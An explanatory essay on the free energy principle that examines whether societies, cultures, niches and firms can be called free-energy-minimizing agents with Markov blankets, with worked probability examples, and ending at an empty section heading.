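# Whether societies and cultures minimize free energy as single agents

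## The free energy principle and the argument for group agents

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of how things that stay distinct from their surroundings behave over time. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed it in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain. According to its current, much broader version, any system with a certain kind of statistical boundary can be described as minimizing variational free energy, a quantity from statistics. The name comes from physics, but the quantity measures how well a set of probabilities fits some data, and computing it doesn't require measuring heat or work.

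Friston and some of his collaborators have since extended the principle beyond single organisms. In the strongest version of their view, a society or culture minimizes free energy just as each of its members does, and is an agent for the same reason they are. The argument uses a few ideas from probability theory.

### Surprise and variational free energy

A generative model is a probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce the observations a system receives. It has a prior, which gives the probability of each hidden state before any observation, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation under each hidden state. A cause is hidden if the system can observe only its effects. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, use the example of a spider, which feels the vibrations of its web but has only indirect access to the fly that makes them.

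Surprise is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under the model, −ln p(o). A certain observation has a surprise of zero, and less probable observations have higher surprise. Surprise in this sense does not require any feeling. A fish out of water is in a surprising state, as Pezzulo, Parr and Friston point out in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior* (2024), because living in water is part of what characterizes a fish. Over the long run, average surprise equals entropy, a measure of how widely a system's states spread out. A system that keeps its surprise low therefore stays within a small range of characteristic states.

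Surprise is usually too hard to compute directly, because finding p(o) means adding up the probability of the observation under every hidden state the model allows. The engineer Bert de Vries (2026) points out in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* that for a small model with 80 parameters, each with ten possible values, this sum has 10^80 terms, roughly one for every electron in the universe.

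Variational free energy gets round the problem. It depends on the observation and on a belief q(s), which in this literature means only a probability distribution over the hidden states s:

F = D_KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the posterior p(s|o), the distribution that Bayes' rule gives after the observation. The second term is the surprise. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so F is never smaller than the surprise. This formula still contains the troublesome p(o), but F also equals the average, under q, of ln q(s) − ln p(s,o), which requires only the belief and the generative model. A system can therefore lower F without calculating its surprise.

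Suppose a cell is in water that is either rich or poor in sugar. In the cell's generative model, the two are equally likely, and a receptor on its surface fires with probability 0.9 in rich water and 0.2 in poor water. The overall probability of firing is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, so when the receptor fires, the surprise is −ln 0.55, or 0.60 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). By Bayes' rule, the probability of rich water is now 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. If the chemistry inside the cell still encodes a belief of 50/50, the divergence between that belief and the Bayesian result is 0.26, and F is 0.86. Once the belief reaches 0.82, the divergence is zero and F equals the surprise, 0.60. The table also includes an intermediate belief and the case in which the receptor doesn't fire.

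| Receptor | Belief that the water is rich | Divergence | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Fires | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Fires | 0.82 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Silent | 0.11 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

### Perception, action and plans

While the receptor fires, a change of belief can lower F from 0.86 only to 0.60, because beliefs affect only the divergence. When the receptor is silent, even a perfect belief leaves F at 0.80. To lower it further, the cell has to swim until the receptor fires, which changes the observation and with it the surprise. Active inference is the account on which a system lowers free energy through perception, by changing its beliefs, and through action, by changing the world.

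The account treats what a system wants as something the system expects. *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to model this, a "preference prior" over the sensory states that the agent is likely to encounter. Modellers usually hold this prior fixed, so the agent cannot reduce the mismatch by lowering its expectations and can only act to make them come true. In the example, the preference is weak because the model gives firing a probability of 0.55 and silence 0.45. A model of a creature that thrives only on sugar would set these probabilities much further apart.

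Choosing between plans takes one more quantity, because the observations that a plan would bring have not yet arrived. Expected free energy is a score for a plan, and lower is better. In de Vries's version it is the sum of a risk and an ambiguity:

G(plan) = D_KL[q(s|plan) || p*(s)] + the average of H(o|s) under q(s|plan)

Here p*(s) is the distribution of states the system prefers. The risk term measures how far the plan's likely results are from that distribution. H(o|s) is the entropy of the observations in a given state, so the ambiguity term penalizes plans that lead to states where observations are uninformative.

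Suppose the cell's preferences give rich water a probability of 0.9. Drifting would leave it in rich water half the time, and swimming on would get it there 80% of the time. Drifting then has a risk of 0.51 and an ambiguity of 0.41, for a total of 0.92. Swimming on has a risk of 0.04 and an ambiguity of 0.36, for a total of 0.40, so it is the better plan. Its ambiguity is lower because the receptor is a little more reliable in rich water. De Vries converts such totals into probabilities of choosing each plan. If nothing else separates the two, the cell swims on about 63% of the time. This comparison requires a model of the future, but a system without one can still lower F for its current observation.

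### The Markov blanket

The example took the cell's boundary for granted. The theory defines boundaries statistically, through the Markov blanket: a set of states that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, then

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

Someone who knows the full state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by examining the outside. The idea comes from Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which variables depend on which. A variable's blanket consists of the variables that influence it, the variables it influences, and any other variables that influence the ones it influences.

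Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside influences the inside, and active states, through which the inside influences the outside. The inside has no direct effect on the sensory states, and the outside has none on the active states. In a cell, the sensory states are those of the surface membrane, and the active states are those of the actin filaments beneath it, which help the cell change shape. Sugar in the water affects a receptor in the membrane, which affects the chemistry inside. That chemistry affects the filaments, which move the cell to a place with more or less sugar. The cell's interior and the water continually influence each other, but only through the membrane and filaments.

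Friston gives a candle flame as an example of something without a Markov blanket, because gas flowing from its surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. In *Variational ecology and the physics of sentient systems*, Ramstead, Constant and colleagues (2019) warn that "active" and "sensory" refer only to relations of statistical dependence, so a thing may have active and sensory states without acting or sensing in the ordinary sense.

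### From a boundary to a belief

De Vries makes three assumptions to get from a Markov blanket to free energy. The first is that the states of the system and its surroundings change by a regular flow plus random noise. The second is that the probability of finding the whole in any given state stays constant over the period of interest, even though energy passes through it. Physicists call this a non-equilibrium steady state. The third is that a Markov blanket separates inside from outside.

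The first two assumptions imply that one part of the flow moves the system back towards its more probable states when noise pushes it away. Another part circulates among equally probable states. Friston compares the combined motion to walking up a winding mountain path. The internal and active states depend on the outside only through the blanket, but on average they still drift towards configurations with less surprise.

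The last step of the derivation introduces beliefs by reading each internal state as encoding a probability distribution over external states. Under that reading, the drift of the internal states is a descent on variational free energy. De Vries says this reading is "not forced by the dynamics themselves". The mapping is also not unique, and for an artificial agent the designer chooses it. A computational study of self-replicating chemical spots, *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026), adds that a blanket is necessary for the inferential reading but not sufficient. There are further conditions, one of which is that a smooth map must link the average internal state to the average external state for each state of the blanket. If many different external conditions went with the same average internal state, the internal state would be a poor record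 of them.

According to Waade and colleagues, versions of the principle that assign probabilities to whole paths through time don't need to assume a steady state. That assumption looks awkward for anything with a history.

### A principle and a hypothesis about mechanisms

Many theories in biology describe what things must do in order to exist. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, instead ask what things must do if they exist. They compare the free energy principle with Hamilton's principle of least action, which a physicist can use to compute the path of a ball but not to learn how to throw one. As a piece of mathematics, they write, the free energy principle is not falsifiable. But a researcher who commits to a specific generative model for a particular system has a theory that observations can refute. Ramstead (2024) makes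 the same argument in *The Free Energy Principle*, and his example of such a test is a 2023 experiment by Isomura and colleagues on networks of living neurons in a dish.

Most neuroscientists use "active inference" to mean a hypothesis about what goes on inside certain systems. Pezzulo and colleagues describe its best-known neural version, predictive coding, in which higher levels of the cortex send predictions down, lower levels send prediction errors up, and the hierarchy adjusts until the errors are small. If brains turned out to work some other way, that would not refute the free energy principle. Waade and colleagues note that a modeller can also use active inference to describe behaviour without accepting the principle.

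The term "active inference" is not used uniformly. Kirchhoff and colleagues associate it with every system that has a Markov blanket, so saying that a society engages in active inference may be a claim about how the society works or may only follow from its having a boundary. These two claims need different support. Evidence for predictive coding in people's brains is about people rather than societies. The general derivation, if it applies to a society at all, leaves open how that society minimizes free energy.

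### From the brain to all scales

Between the mid-2000s and 2010, Friston presented the free energy principle first as a theory of the cortex and then as a candidate for a unified theory of the brain. *On Bayesian mechanics*, a 2023 paper by Ramstead, Friston and others, acknowledges that the word "theory" in this early work suggested the principle could be directly confirmed or disconfirmed, and that later work treats it more as a framework for modelling.

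*Life as we know it* (2013) decisively widened the principle's scope. Until then, the argument was that a system which failed to minimize free energy would disperse, so whatever survives must minimize it. Friston reversed this, arguing that any system that exists "will appear to minimize free energy". He supported the claim with what he called a heuristic proof and with simulations of a "primordial soup", in which many small units interact through short-range forces. Distant units cannot affect each other directly, and the units between them form a blanket.

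Five years later, Ramstead, Badcock and Friston (2018), in *Answering Schrödinger's question*, extended this account to every scale and called it variational neuroethology. Cells have blankets, an organ consists of cells inside a further blanket, its epithelium, and the body encloses the organs, and so on at larger scales. One of their examples of a blanket, a set of carefully chosen nodes of the World Wide Web around a particular province, lies outside any organism. The 2019 follow-up on variational ecology promised a physics of systems "from cells to societies".

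### The argument

Put together, these steps yield an argument with four premises.

1. Whatever persists as a distinct thing has a Markov blanket.
2. Societies and cultures persist as distinct things.
3. Whatever has a Markov blanket minimizes free energy.
4. Whatever minimizes free energy is an agent.

It follows that societies and cultures are agents.

The first premise is close to a definition. Ramstead and colleagues wrote in 2019 that for a system to exist, it must by definition show a robust conditional independence from what lies outside it, and Ramstead later called the account of thinghood "stipulative". Counterexamples can't refute a stipulation, but a stipulation can exclude things we ordinarily say exist. A candle flame can visibly burn for hours, yet Friston denies that it has a Markov blanket, so anyone who agrees with him must say that the flame is not a thing in the technical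 sense. Likewise, a society's name, territory and thousand-year history do not show that it is a thing in that sense.

The second premise therefore needs the most empirical support. Ramstead lists societies, along with rocks and trees, as things in the technical sense, but does not prove this in a short encyclopedia entry. De Vries is more specific, and counts several agents together as a higher-level agent if they influence one another only through their blankets, if the processes within each run faster than the exchanges between them, and if the group as a whole has a steady state of its own. He illustrates these conditions schematically with a team of football-playing robots, but gives no formal derivation for the team.

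The third premise leaves out a qualification that the derivation requires. Friston wrote "appear to minimize", and de Vries writes that one may interpret the dynamics as minimization once the extra reading is in place. The qualification matters because the fourth premise depends on the unqualified claim. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that we can think of any system with a Markov blanket as a rudimentary, or possibly sophisticated, "agent". They recognize that this includes coupled pendulums, and they separate "mere" active inference from an "adaptive" kind that they require for autonomy. *As One and Many* is less guarded and treats a collective with its own blanket as an agent in its own right. A recent theory of agency, *A Matter of Time* (2026), rejects the inference outright. On that theory, blankets and active inference redescribe an organization that other facts about a system must establish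 first, and having a blanket does not make anything alive, autonomous or an agent.

The argument is valid only if "minimizes free energy" means the same thing in the third and fourth premises. If it means that the system can be described as a minimizer, a derivation supports the third premise, but the fourth implies that pendulums are agents. If it instead means that the system uses a generative model to select its actions, the fourth premise is much more plausible, but a Markov blanket is no longer enough to establish the third.

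## What is claimed of communities, cultures and ecosystems

Advocates of the extended principle write that communities, cultures and ecosystems minimize free energy. "Minimize" was already ambiguous in the argument above, and here the subject is ambiguous too, because a statement about a community may be about the people in it. The main texts appeared between 2016 and 2020, mostly from overlapping groups of authors, and they don't all support the same claim.

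### Four readings

On the most modest reading, the claim that a group minimizes free energy means that each member lowers its own. For example, a driver in Britain keeps left and expects oncoming cars to pass on the right. Other drivers do the same, so surprising encounters are rare. The observations, beliefs and actions all belong to individual drivers, and the country is only the setting in which their expectations come true.

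A slightly larger claim is that the members' total free energy falls, as the drivers' total does when learners and visitors pick up the rule. This still requires only the drivers' own beliefs and observations, so the total can fall without the group having a free energy of its own.

The modelling claim is that researchers can usefully model a group as if it minimized free energy. A transport researcher might describe traffic as a whole with a few variables, such as its average speed and the share of drivers on the correct side of the road, and find that a free energy defined over those variables predicts how they change. Researchers can fit a model of this type to a great many things, so a useful one should at least predict something that separate models of the drivers would not predict as easily.

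The strong claim is that a group itself minimizes free energy and is therefore an agent. For traffic to qualify, some state of the traffic would have to encode a belief about conditions outside it, and the traffic as a whole would have to act on that belief. It is hard to think of such a state. A shipping company with a forecasting office is a more promising example, since the office produces a forecast and the company sends out its ships accordingly.

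Anyone who accepts the strong claim will probably accept the modelling claim too, but the reverse doesn't hold. Evidence about individual drivers establishes neither claim. Anyone arguing about the group has to specify which of the group's states are internal, what the group observes and what its model represents.

### Blankets within blankets

Variational neuroethology is named after ethology, the study of animal behaviour. The ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked four questions about any trait: what it is for, how it evolved, how it develops during a life, and what mechanism produces it. Ramstead and colleagues combined these questions with the free energy principle in 2018 because they thought the principle alone put only modest constraints on what living things are like. The principle describes what all living things share, and answers to Tinbergen's questions add the details of a particular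 species.

The claims share a picture of the universe as Markov blankets "all the way up, and all the way down". According to page 8, the imperative to minimize free energy is the same at every level, but the means differ. A brain uses something like predictive coding, while evolution uses a counterpart of Bayesian model selection, a statistical procedure that compares whole models by how well they account for the data.

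Larger things also change more slowly. Ramstead and colleagues compare moving between levels to zooming in and out of a photograph, and add that purposeful movements at one scale become fast random noise at the next scale up. For example, the purpose of a woman's trip to the bakery is obvious to her neighbour, but the trip is noise in a study of how her city grew over a century.

To build one level from the level below, a modeller starts with a list of variables and which ones influence which. The modeller sorts them into units, each with some internal states and a blanket around them, then discards the internal states because they affect other units only through the blankets. For each unit, the modeller replaces the blanket states with a few weighted mixtures that change slowly, and treats faster fluctuations as noise. These mixtures are the variables of the next level, where the modeller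 can repeat the procedure. If the units were people, the procedure would discard their private thoughts and keep only the lasting patterns in what they say and do to one another.

In their 2019 paper on variational ecology, Ramstead and colleagues point out that the sorting requires only the record of connections, so a researcher could apply it to links in a social media network. In the paper's examples, however, the researcher specifies how many internal states to look for at each level, so two researchers who picked different numbers could divide the same network differently.

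The 2018 paper has passages that support both readings of the claim about groups. On page 5, Ramstead and colleagues say that they use scales purely for description, and that moving between scales changes the level of description but not the system. This fits the modelling claim. But they also make claims about what exists. On the same page they say that surprise-reducing dynamics must operate at every level to supply blankets for the level above, and two pages later that the existence of each level depends on all the others. The two positions are compatible, because a property can belong to a large-scale description and still be real, as temperature does. However, physicists can measure the temperature of a particular gas, while the 2018 paper does not identify the internal, sensory and active states of any particular society. Its step-by-step example goes from cells to organs to the body.

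### Shared expectations about what deserves attention

Near its end, on page 13, the paper claims that "cultural ensembles minimise free energy by enculturing their members", so that the members share a set of "precision-weighting priors". Precision is the reliability that a model assigns to a signal, and it determines how far the signal changes a belief. If a prior estimate and a new signal have equal precision, the updated estimate lies halfway between them. If the signal is four times as precise, the estimate moves four-fifths of the way to the signal. A precision-weighting prior is an expectation about which signals are reliable and so deserve attention. Two people who grew up giving the same weight to a lowered gaze will draw similar conclusions from the same conversation.

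The grammatical subject of that sentence is the cultural ensemble, but everything described after "by" happens to its members. The sentence is based on *Cultural Affordances* (Ramstead, Veissière and Kirmayer, 2016), which examines how people internalize conventions, partly as explicit knowledge and partly as know-how. *Cultural Affordances* explains this through individuals' expectations, including their expectations about what other people expect. The 2018 paper's diagram of human cognition shows the free energy of an individual agent, who belongs to a subgroup within a larger class.

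An advocate could reasonably reply that we say a brain predicts things even though its neurons do all the processing. In the same way, a culture could lower its own free energy by shaping its members, and describing how the members change would explain how the culture does it. This comparison shows that the strong claim is coherent, but it gives little reason to believe it. Neuroscientists can identify a brain's sensory inputs and outputs and test what it predicts, but the 2018 paper does not list a culture's inputs and outputs.

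The paper puts a Markov blanket, or boundary, around *Homo sapiens*, which it takes to include every individual who is alive or has ever lived. It treats cultural practices as one more set of scales inside that blanket, so it gives no explicit boundary to a single culture, which is what the strong claim is about.

The paper's most concrete example of a group is a scientific discipline. Ramstead and colleagues suggest using scientometrics, the quantitative study of scientific publications, to examine how disciplines reduce their prediction errors over time. A discipline publishes its predictions and its data, so a researcher could at least try to measure the mismatch between them. Such a study could support the modelling claim. They present this as a promising avenue, and call extending their theory of the human mind to culture an open question.

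For cultures, the 2018 paper mainly supports the reading about individual members. It asserts the group readings in general terms, as a consequence of a theory that covers every scale.

### Which boundary counts

Philosophers disagree about where a mind ends. Jakob Hohwy uses the Markov blanket to argue that it ends with the nervous system, at the sensory receptors on one side and mainly at the spinal cord on the other. His opponents count the rest of the body as part of the mind, and some also count tools and surroundings. In *Multiscale integration* (2019), Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that a cognitive system has many nested boundaries, from parts of a cell up to the whole species, and that none has a special status. In their view, the relevant boundary depends on the phenomenon and on what the researcher wants to explain.

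Their example is body temperature. When the body moves away from 36.5 °C, sensory cells in the skin react, hairs rise, and the nervous system may trigger shivering. A person who is too hot takes off clothes or, like Bedouins in the desert, puts on a robe. A physiologist studying skin and an anthropologist studying dress would draw the boundary in different places, and neither would be wrong. Even in the cultural case, though, a person puts on the robe, and the culture supplies a solution that other people worked out earlier.

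Multiscale integration doesn't immediately rule out the strong claim, because a boundary can be a real feature of the world even if explanatory interests determine which boundary we study. On this account, a system's own dynamics create its blankets, and only the choice among them depends on interests. Similarly, a map of Switzerland can show language areas or river basins, and the user's purpose decides which map is better without changing where the rivers flow.

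The strong claim runs into difficulty when it moves from a society having a blanket to its being an agent. If every nested blanket makes an agent, a society may be one, but so are each citizen's organs, the cells in those organs, and the combined system of an organism and its surroundings. Calling a society an agent would then tell us very little about it. If instead only the boundary relevant to a given inquiry marks out an agent, a society would be an agent when a sociologist studies it but not when a neurologist studies its members. This conflicts with the claim that a society minimizes free energy in its own right, which is meant to hold whatever is being studied.

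A defender could answer that the same reasoning also counts against the agency of individual people, who are surely agents whatever a neurologist is studying. That's true, but it shows that the case for a person's agency never depended on the Markov blanket. It depends on evidence that people make plans, notice when the plans are failing and change them. The case for a society would need similar evidence, which multiscale integration does not provide.

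Other passages of the paper move further from the strong claim. Ramstead and colleagues describe a generative model as a tool that scientists use to explain a system and, more speculatively, as a path that the system may also follow. They even write that "the free energy may or may not exist". They care more about the causal effect of the beliefs that guide action, and they attribute these beliefs to "organisms and groups of organisms". If free energy may not exist, minimizing it can hardly be what makes a group an agent. Having beliefs might make it one, but Ramstead and colleagues don't explain what it means for a group, as distinct from its members, to have a belief.

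Their proposal for systems larger than an organism is cautious. They suggest that a researcher could write a generative model of such a system, for example an insect together with the leaf it eats, and simulate how outside factors change its free energy. This is the modelling claim, offered as a research programme. *Have we lost our minds?* (Ramstead, 2019), a doctoral thesis that reprints this paper and three companion papers, goes a little further in its summary and calls the boundaries themselves "interest-relative". Taken literally, this would make a boundary's existence, as well as its relevance, depend on the observer's interests, so the strong claim would have no observer-independent boundary.

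### The footpath across the park

Jelle Bruineberg and Casper Hesp, and separately Laurence Kirmayer, published comments on the 2018 paper questioning whether Markov blankets suit anything larger than an organism. They suggested that social phenomena might be too short-lived or too fragile to have one. Ramstead and colleagues largely conceded the point in their 2019 paper on variational ecology. They write in the introduction that variational neuroethology had yet to offer a way to pick out systems beyond the organism in its environment, such as societies and ecosystems. In a later section, they acknowledge that the theory does not explain how large groups organize themselves into higher-order blankets.

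This is a significant concession. The researchers' 2018 theory was that the same principle held at every scale, but a year later they acknowledged that they couldn't yet say which large-scale things it applied to.

They looked for a remedy in the niche, the part of the environment that organisms have shaped and depend on. Beavers build dams, later beavers inherit and repair them, and the dams change the conditions in which all of them live. Biologists call this niche construction. The researchers add the idea of an affordance, an action that an environment makes possible for someone with the right abilities. A staircase, for example, makes climbing possible for an adult but not for a newborn.

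Their main illustration is the path that people wear into the grass by taking the same short cut across a park. A newcomer who sees it can infer that it leads to the other side, even without knowing the layout of the neighbourhood. In terms of expected free energy, the path lowers the ambiguity of the newcomer's plan. If there is no path and the newcomer has to judge from gaps between the trees whether there is an exit ahead, and this cue is right 70% of the time, the cue's entropy is 0.61 nats. If a visible path is right 95% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.20 nats.

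So far the free energy belongs to the walkers. The authors then reverse the viewpoint. If a walker is learning about the niche, they argue, the niche also "appears to learn about and predict" the walker, and it has sensory and active states of its own. It "senses" people through what they do to it and "acts" on them by offering things to do. Its internal states are those parts of the physical environment that organisms have altered through their past activity. The authors exclude changes due to volcanic eruptions and tsunamis, which carry no information about the inhabitants. They also note that grass records people's habits far better than a concrete pavement does. Applied to the park, their scheme looks roughly like this:

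| Type of state | For a walker | For the park as a niche |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | States of the brain | The pattern of worn and unworn grass |
| Sensory | The sight of the path | The effect of footsteps on the ground |
| Active | Steps | The path as an invitation to cross |
| External | The layout of the park | The habits of the people who cross it |

Here too, "senses" and "acts" refer only to statistical dependence. Nothing in the table requires the park to have preferences or to choose between plans.

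Their argument that the niche as a whole minimizes free energy has two parts. The first is that each of the blankets making up the niche minimizes free energy. This premise is about the components, so applying it to the whole requires an account of how they combine. The second is that if the niche and all its constituents reach some form of ergodicity, the niche will look exactly like a free-energy minimizer to an observer looking down from above. A system is ergodic, roughly, if the share of time it spends in each state over a long period matches the probability of that state. A park that the council redesigns every few years may never become ergodic, and the paper does not test whether any real niche meets the condition.

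It is also unclear what the minimizer would be, because the paper describes it in two ways. In one passage, the internal states of the niche include the network of fellow creatures along with their paths and inventions, and the blanket separates one niche from another. This is close to a community with its territory. In the later and more detailed passage, which the table follows, the internal states are the altered ground, and regularities in people's behaviour are external. If the later version is right, the paper's conclusion is that the park models the walkers. The walkers would then not form an agent, because they would be part of the world the park models.

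The paper also suggests that the niche becomes part of the model that each organism uses. The path would then be a kind of external memory that the walkers share, as a family shares a shopping list. This interpretation fits the example well and doesn't assume any minds beyond those of the walkers.

Variational ecology adds a physical medium through which people who never meet can coordinate. This strengthens the account of how members lower their own free energy, and gives modellers a definite component to include in a model of the larger system. In their conclusion, Ramstead and colleagues go further and write that groups "collectively enact a generative model" of their relation to the niche. They also sketch an employer with an implicit model, in which a receptionist serves as a sensory state. These remarks lean towards the strong claim, but the detailed argument is about niches that "appear"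 to infer.

### Learning a culture from other people

*Thinking through other minds* (Veissière, Constant and colleagues, 2019), the best-known application of free energy to culture, makes the fewest claims about groups. It seeks to explain how people acquire shared habits, norms and expectations so reliably. It proposes that people infer what others expect of the world and of them by taking part in patterned cultural practices, which direct their attention and behaviour. For example, a guest at an unfamiliar kind of dinner watches when the others begin to eat. According to the paper, information about other people's expectations is the main source of regularity that humans use to predict events and organize what they do.

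In this account the learner is always an individual. The culture consists of expectations that many individuals share, together with the practices and places that help new members pick them up. *Regimes of Expectations* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2019) takes the same approach to conformity and decision-making. It defines a regime of expectations as a set of expectations about the world that is characteristic of a cultural group. Individual agents acquire the regime as they grow up, by seeking out the information that is treated as important in their culture. The fact that the regime is characteristic of the group does not imply that the group itself is an agent with expectations.

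Kirmayer, who had doubted in print that the formalism suited social phenomena, is a co-author of *Thinking through other minds*. The two positions are consistent, because a theory of how individuals learn a culture doesn't need a Markov blanket around the culture. The article drew 29 commentaries, one titled "Choosing a Markov blanket". The reply by Kirmayer and his co-authors, *TTOM in action* (2020), lists the significance of Markov blankets among the points to clarify, along with differences between individuals within a culture. It describes its subject as the human capacity to acquire cultural knowledge, norms and practices. Because that capacity belongs to people, the theory could be entirely correct even if no culture has ever minimized a free energy of its own.

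### Boundaries inside institutions

The idea of a cultural blanket comes from a related discussion in the philosophy of cultural evolution. It refers to separations between parts of an institution, not to a boundary around a whole culture. The institutions, such as courts, exist to reach well-founded judgements. Their parts keep track of different facts, and the judgements improve if errors in one part don't spread to the others.

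Suppose a court considers an event as likely as not, and two witnesses each report correctly 80% of the time. If they have never spoken to each other and both report the event, its probability rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. If the second witness only repeats what the first said, the probability rises only to 0.80. In the first case the reports are independent once we know what happened, so in a Bayesian network the event forms the entire Markov blanket of each report. Keeping witnesses apart before they testify is a deliberate way to create this independence. One can read the history of legal systems as a gradual improvement in such separations, and some criticisms of present-day courts as demands for more of them. For instance, a forensic analyst who knows whom the police suspect is not an independent source of evidence.

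This proposal is more specific than a blanket around a society, since it identifies the parts of the court, explains what separating them does and implies that removing the separation will make verdicts worse. It also gives the modelling claim a collective result to apply to, because no single witness or analyst delivers the verdict. But the blankets lie between the parts of the court, and they could all be in place without a boundary between the court as a whole and the society around it.

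## Whether a society has a Markov blanket

The separations inside a court are between its parts, but the argument for group agents requires a boundary around a whole society. Its first two premises imply that societies persist as distinct things and that each has a Markov blanket. Firms are a convenient place to start because they have fewer parts than societies and because advocates of the extended principle have described how a firm might fit the definition.

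### A firm drawn as a graph

Ramstead and colleagues' paper on variational ecology describes an institution in which the receptionist is a sensory state because she takes calls from outside. A public relations officer who issues press releases is an active state, and an employee who deals only with other employees is an internal state. Friston gives similar examples in an interview, *Karl Friston — Functioning Brains and Psychotic Societies*. The drivers who take goods away from a factory belong to its active states, and journalists gathering information might be sensory states of a society.

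We can draw a small firm of this kind as an undirected graph, in which a line joins two variables if they still depend on each other when we know all the others. Let I1 and I2 be two employees, S the reception desk, A the press office, E1 a customer who telephones and E2 a member of the public who reads the press releases. The links are I1–I2, I1–S, I2–A, S–E1 and A–E2, which form a chain:

E1 – S – I1 – I2 – A – E2

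*Introduction to Graphical Modelling* (2010) explains that a variable's Markov blanket in an undirected graph consists of its neighbours. The blanket of a set of variables consists of their neighbours outside the set, so the blanket of {I1, I2} is {S, A}. Someone who knows the state of the reception desk and the press office learns nothing more about the customer by questioning the two employees.

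The graph has no arrows, so it doesn't show which part of the blanket is sensory and which is active. For S to be sensory, the employees must have no direct effect on it. Real receptionists take instructions from colleagues, for example to tell callers that the manager is out. The blanket can remain in this case, because S still separates I1 from the customer, but S no longer meets the theory's definition of a sensory state.

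### A private letter

Now suppose that I1 starts writing privately to the customer, which adds the link I1–E1. There are two obvious ways to redraw the boundary.

| Links | Internal | Blanket | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | I1, I2 | S, A | E1, E2 |
| With the letter, both employees kept inside | I1, I2 | S, A, E1 | E2 |
| With the letter, customer kept outside | I2 | I1, A | S, E1, E2 |

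In the first redrawing, the customer becomes part of the firm's boundary. In the second, I2 is the only internal state left, and the reception desk is outside the firm with the customers. Neither version matches what the staff, the tax office or the customer would call the firm.

The letter matters because it carries information that bypasses reception. Suppose an observer knows everything reception and the press office have done, and puts the probability that the customer is about to leave at 30%. In the original firm, reading I1's diary would not change this estimate. After the correspondence begins, I1 may mention a complaint in the diary. If such an entry is nine times as likely when the customer is about to leave as when she isn't, reading it raises the probability to 79%.

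A defender can reasonably reply that one letter is negligible and that the firm still has a blanket, at least approximately. But a firm's staff are normally in direct contact with the outside world. Sugar in the water can affect a molecule inside a cell only through the membrane, whereas every employee sees and hears things outside the firm, goes home in the evening and may well be friends with a customer. If we count these contacts, nearly all the employees become part of the blanket and hardly anyone remains inside.

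Some societies have come closer to having a Markov blanket. From the 1640s until the 1850s, Japan's rulers confined Dutch traders to Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, and channelled most other foreign contact through a few domains and licensed merchants. Dejima was something like a sensory and active state of the country, and smuggling, like a private letter, bypassed the official channels. Present-day Japan, with its tourists, imports and internet connections, is much further from having a blanket, but few people would say it is less of a society.

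### Separation without distance

Ramstead and colleagues argue that a Markov blanket is statistical rather than spatial, so being scattered over the world doesn't prevent a society's members from sharing one. Soldiers in a battalion, for example, belong to one system without touching each other. In the interview, Friston likewise says that a nation's blanket depends on who is talking to whom, not on a location on a map.

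This reply is correct within its limits, because the published procedure for finding a boundary needs only a record of who influences whom. The procedure starts from a densely connected state, adds closely coupled states until the set is large enough, and then identifies the set's Markov blanket. It repeats this with the remaining states until it has assigned every state.

However, such a record contains too many boundaries. In the original six-part chain, 17 unbroken stretches have a blanket with at least one variable beyond it. The two employees form one such stretch, and the receptionist and I1 form another, with the customer and I2 as their blanket. The four variables in the middle of the chain have two links each, so nothing in the procedure favors starting with an employee. After the private letter, I1 has three links, more than any other variable. If the researcher then asks for one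 internal state, the procedure selects I1 and puts the customer in the blanket.

Friston accepts that one can draw blankets in many ways. This is consistent with a theory of nested boundaries, but it weakens the second premise. If having a blanket makes a firm a distinct thing, then the receptionist and one of her colleagues, taken together, are also a distinct thing. An advocate needs another fact that singles out the firm, such as how long its boundary lasts or how little information leaks across it.

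### Short lives and changing members

Kirmayer raised doubts about social blankets, including how long they last, and so did Bruineberg and Hesp in *Beyond blanket terms* (2018). In Ramstead and colleagues' summary of these criticisms, one possible response was to apply the free energy principle only to organisms and use other ideas from evolutionary theory to explain how organisms relate to their surroundings.

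The objection is convincing for a crowd at a bus stop but less so for a parliament. Its strength depends on how long the boundary lasts compared with the processes inside it, and a parliament's rules may stay the same for decades while its debates take hours. Friston argues that larger blankets usually last longer, and predicts that the borders between warring domains in feudal Japan would have changed faster than the border of Japan as a whole. This generalization has notable exceptions among societies, such as the University of Oxford, which is a small part of the United Kingdom but several centuries older.

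A secondary school replaces all its pupils within about seven years and remains the same school. If this turnover of members ruled out a Markov blanket, cells would not have one either, since a cell of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its entire outer membrane in roughly four to ten minutes. A modeller can also let each variable stand for a post instead of a person, so that S is whoever is at the reception desk today.

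Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, offer a more general solution. Their algorithm tracks many small elements over time and labels each one as part of an object's inside, its boundary or its surroundings. The labels can change as the elements move, and the algorithm favours divisions that make the overall behaviour simple to describe. In one test it labelled the parts of a burning fuse, where the boundary moves and is made of new material at each moment. They also say that flames can have Markov blankets, contrary to Friston's earlier view of the candle.

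This answers the objection that a thing with changing parts can't have a blanket, but it doesn't fully explain why a school with new pupils, new teachers and a new building is the same school. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), which examines Friston's earlier simulations, notes that a Markov blanket in those simulations accounts only for identity in space. It separates what belongs to a thing at one time from what doesn't. The school's charter, its funding and the people who keep filling its posts probably explain most of why it remains the same school over time.

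### Belonging to several groups at once

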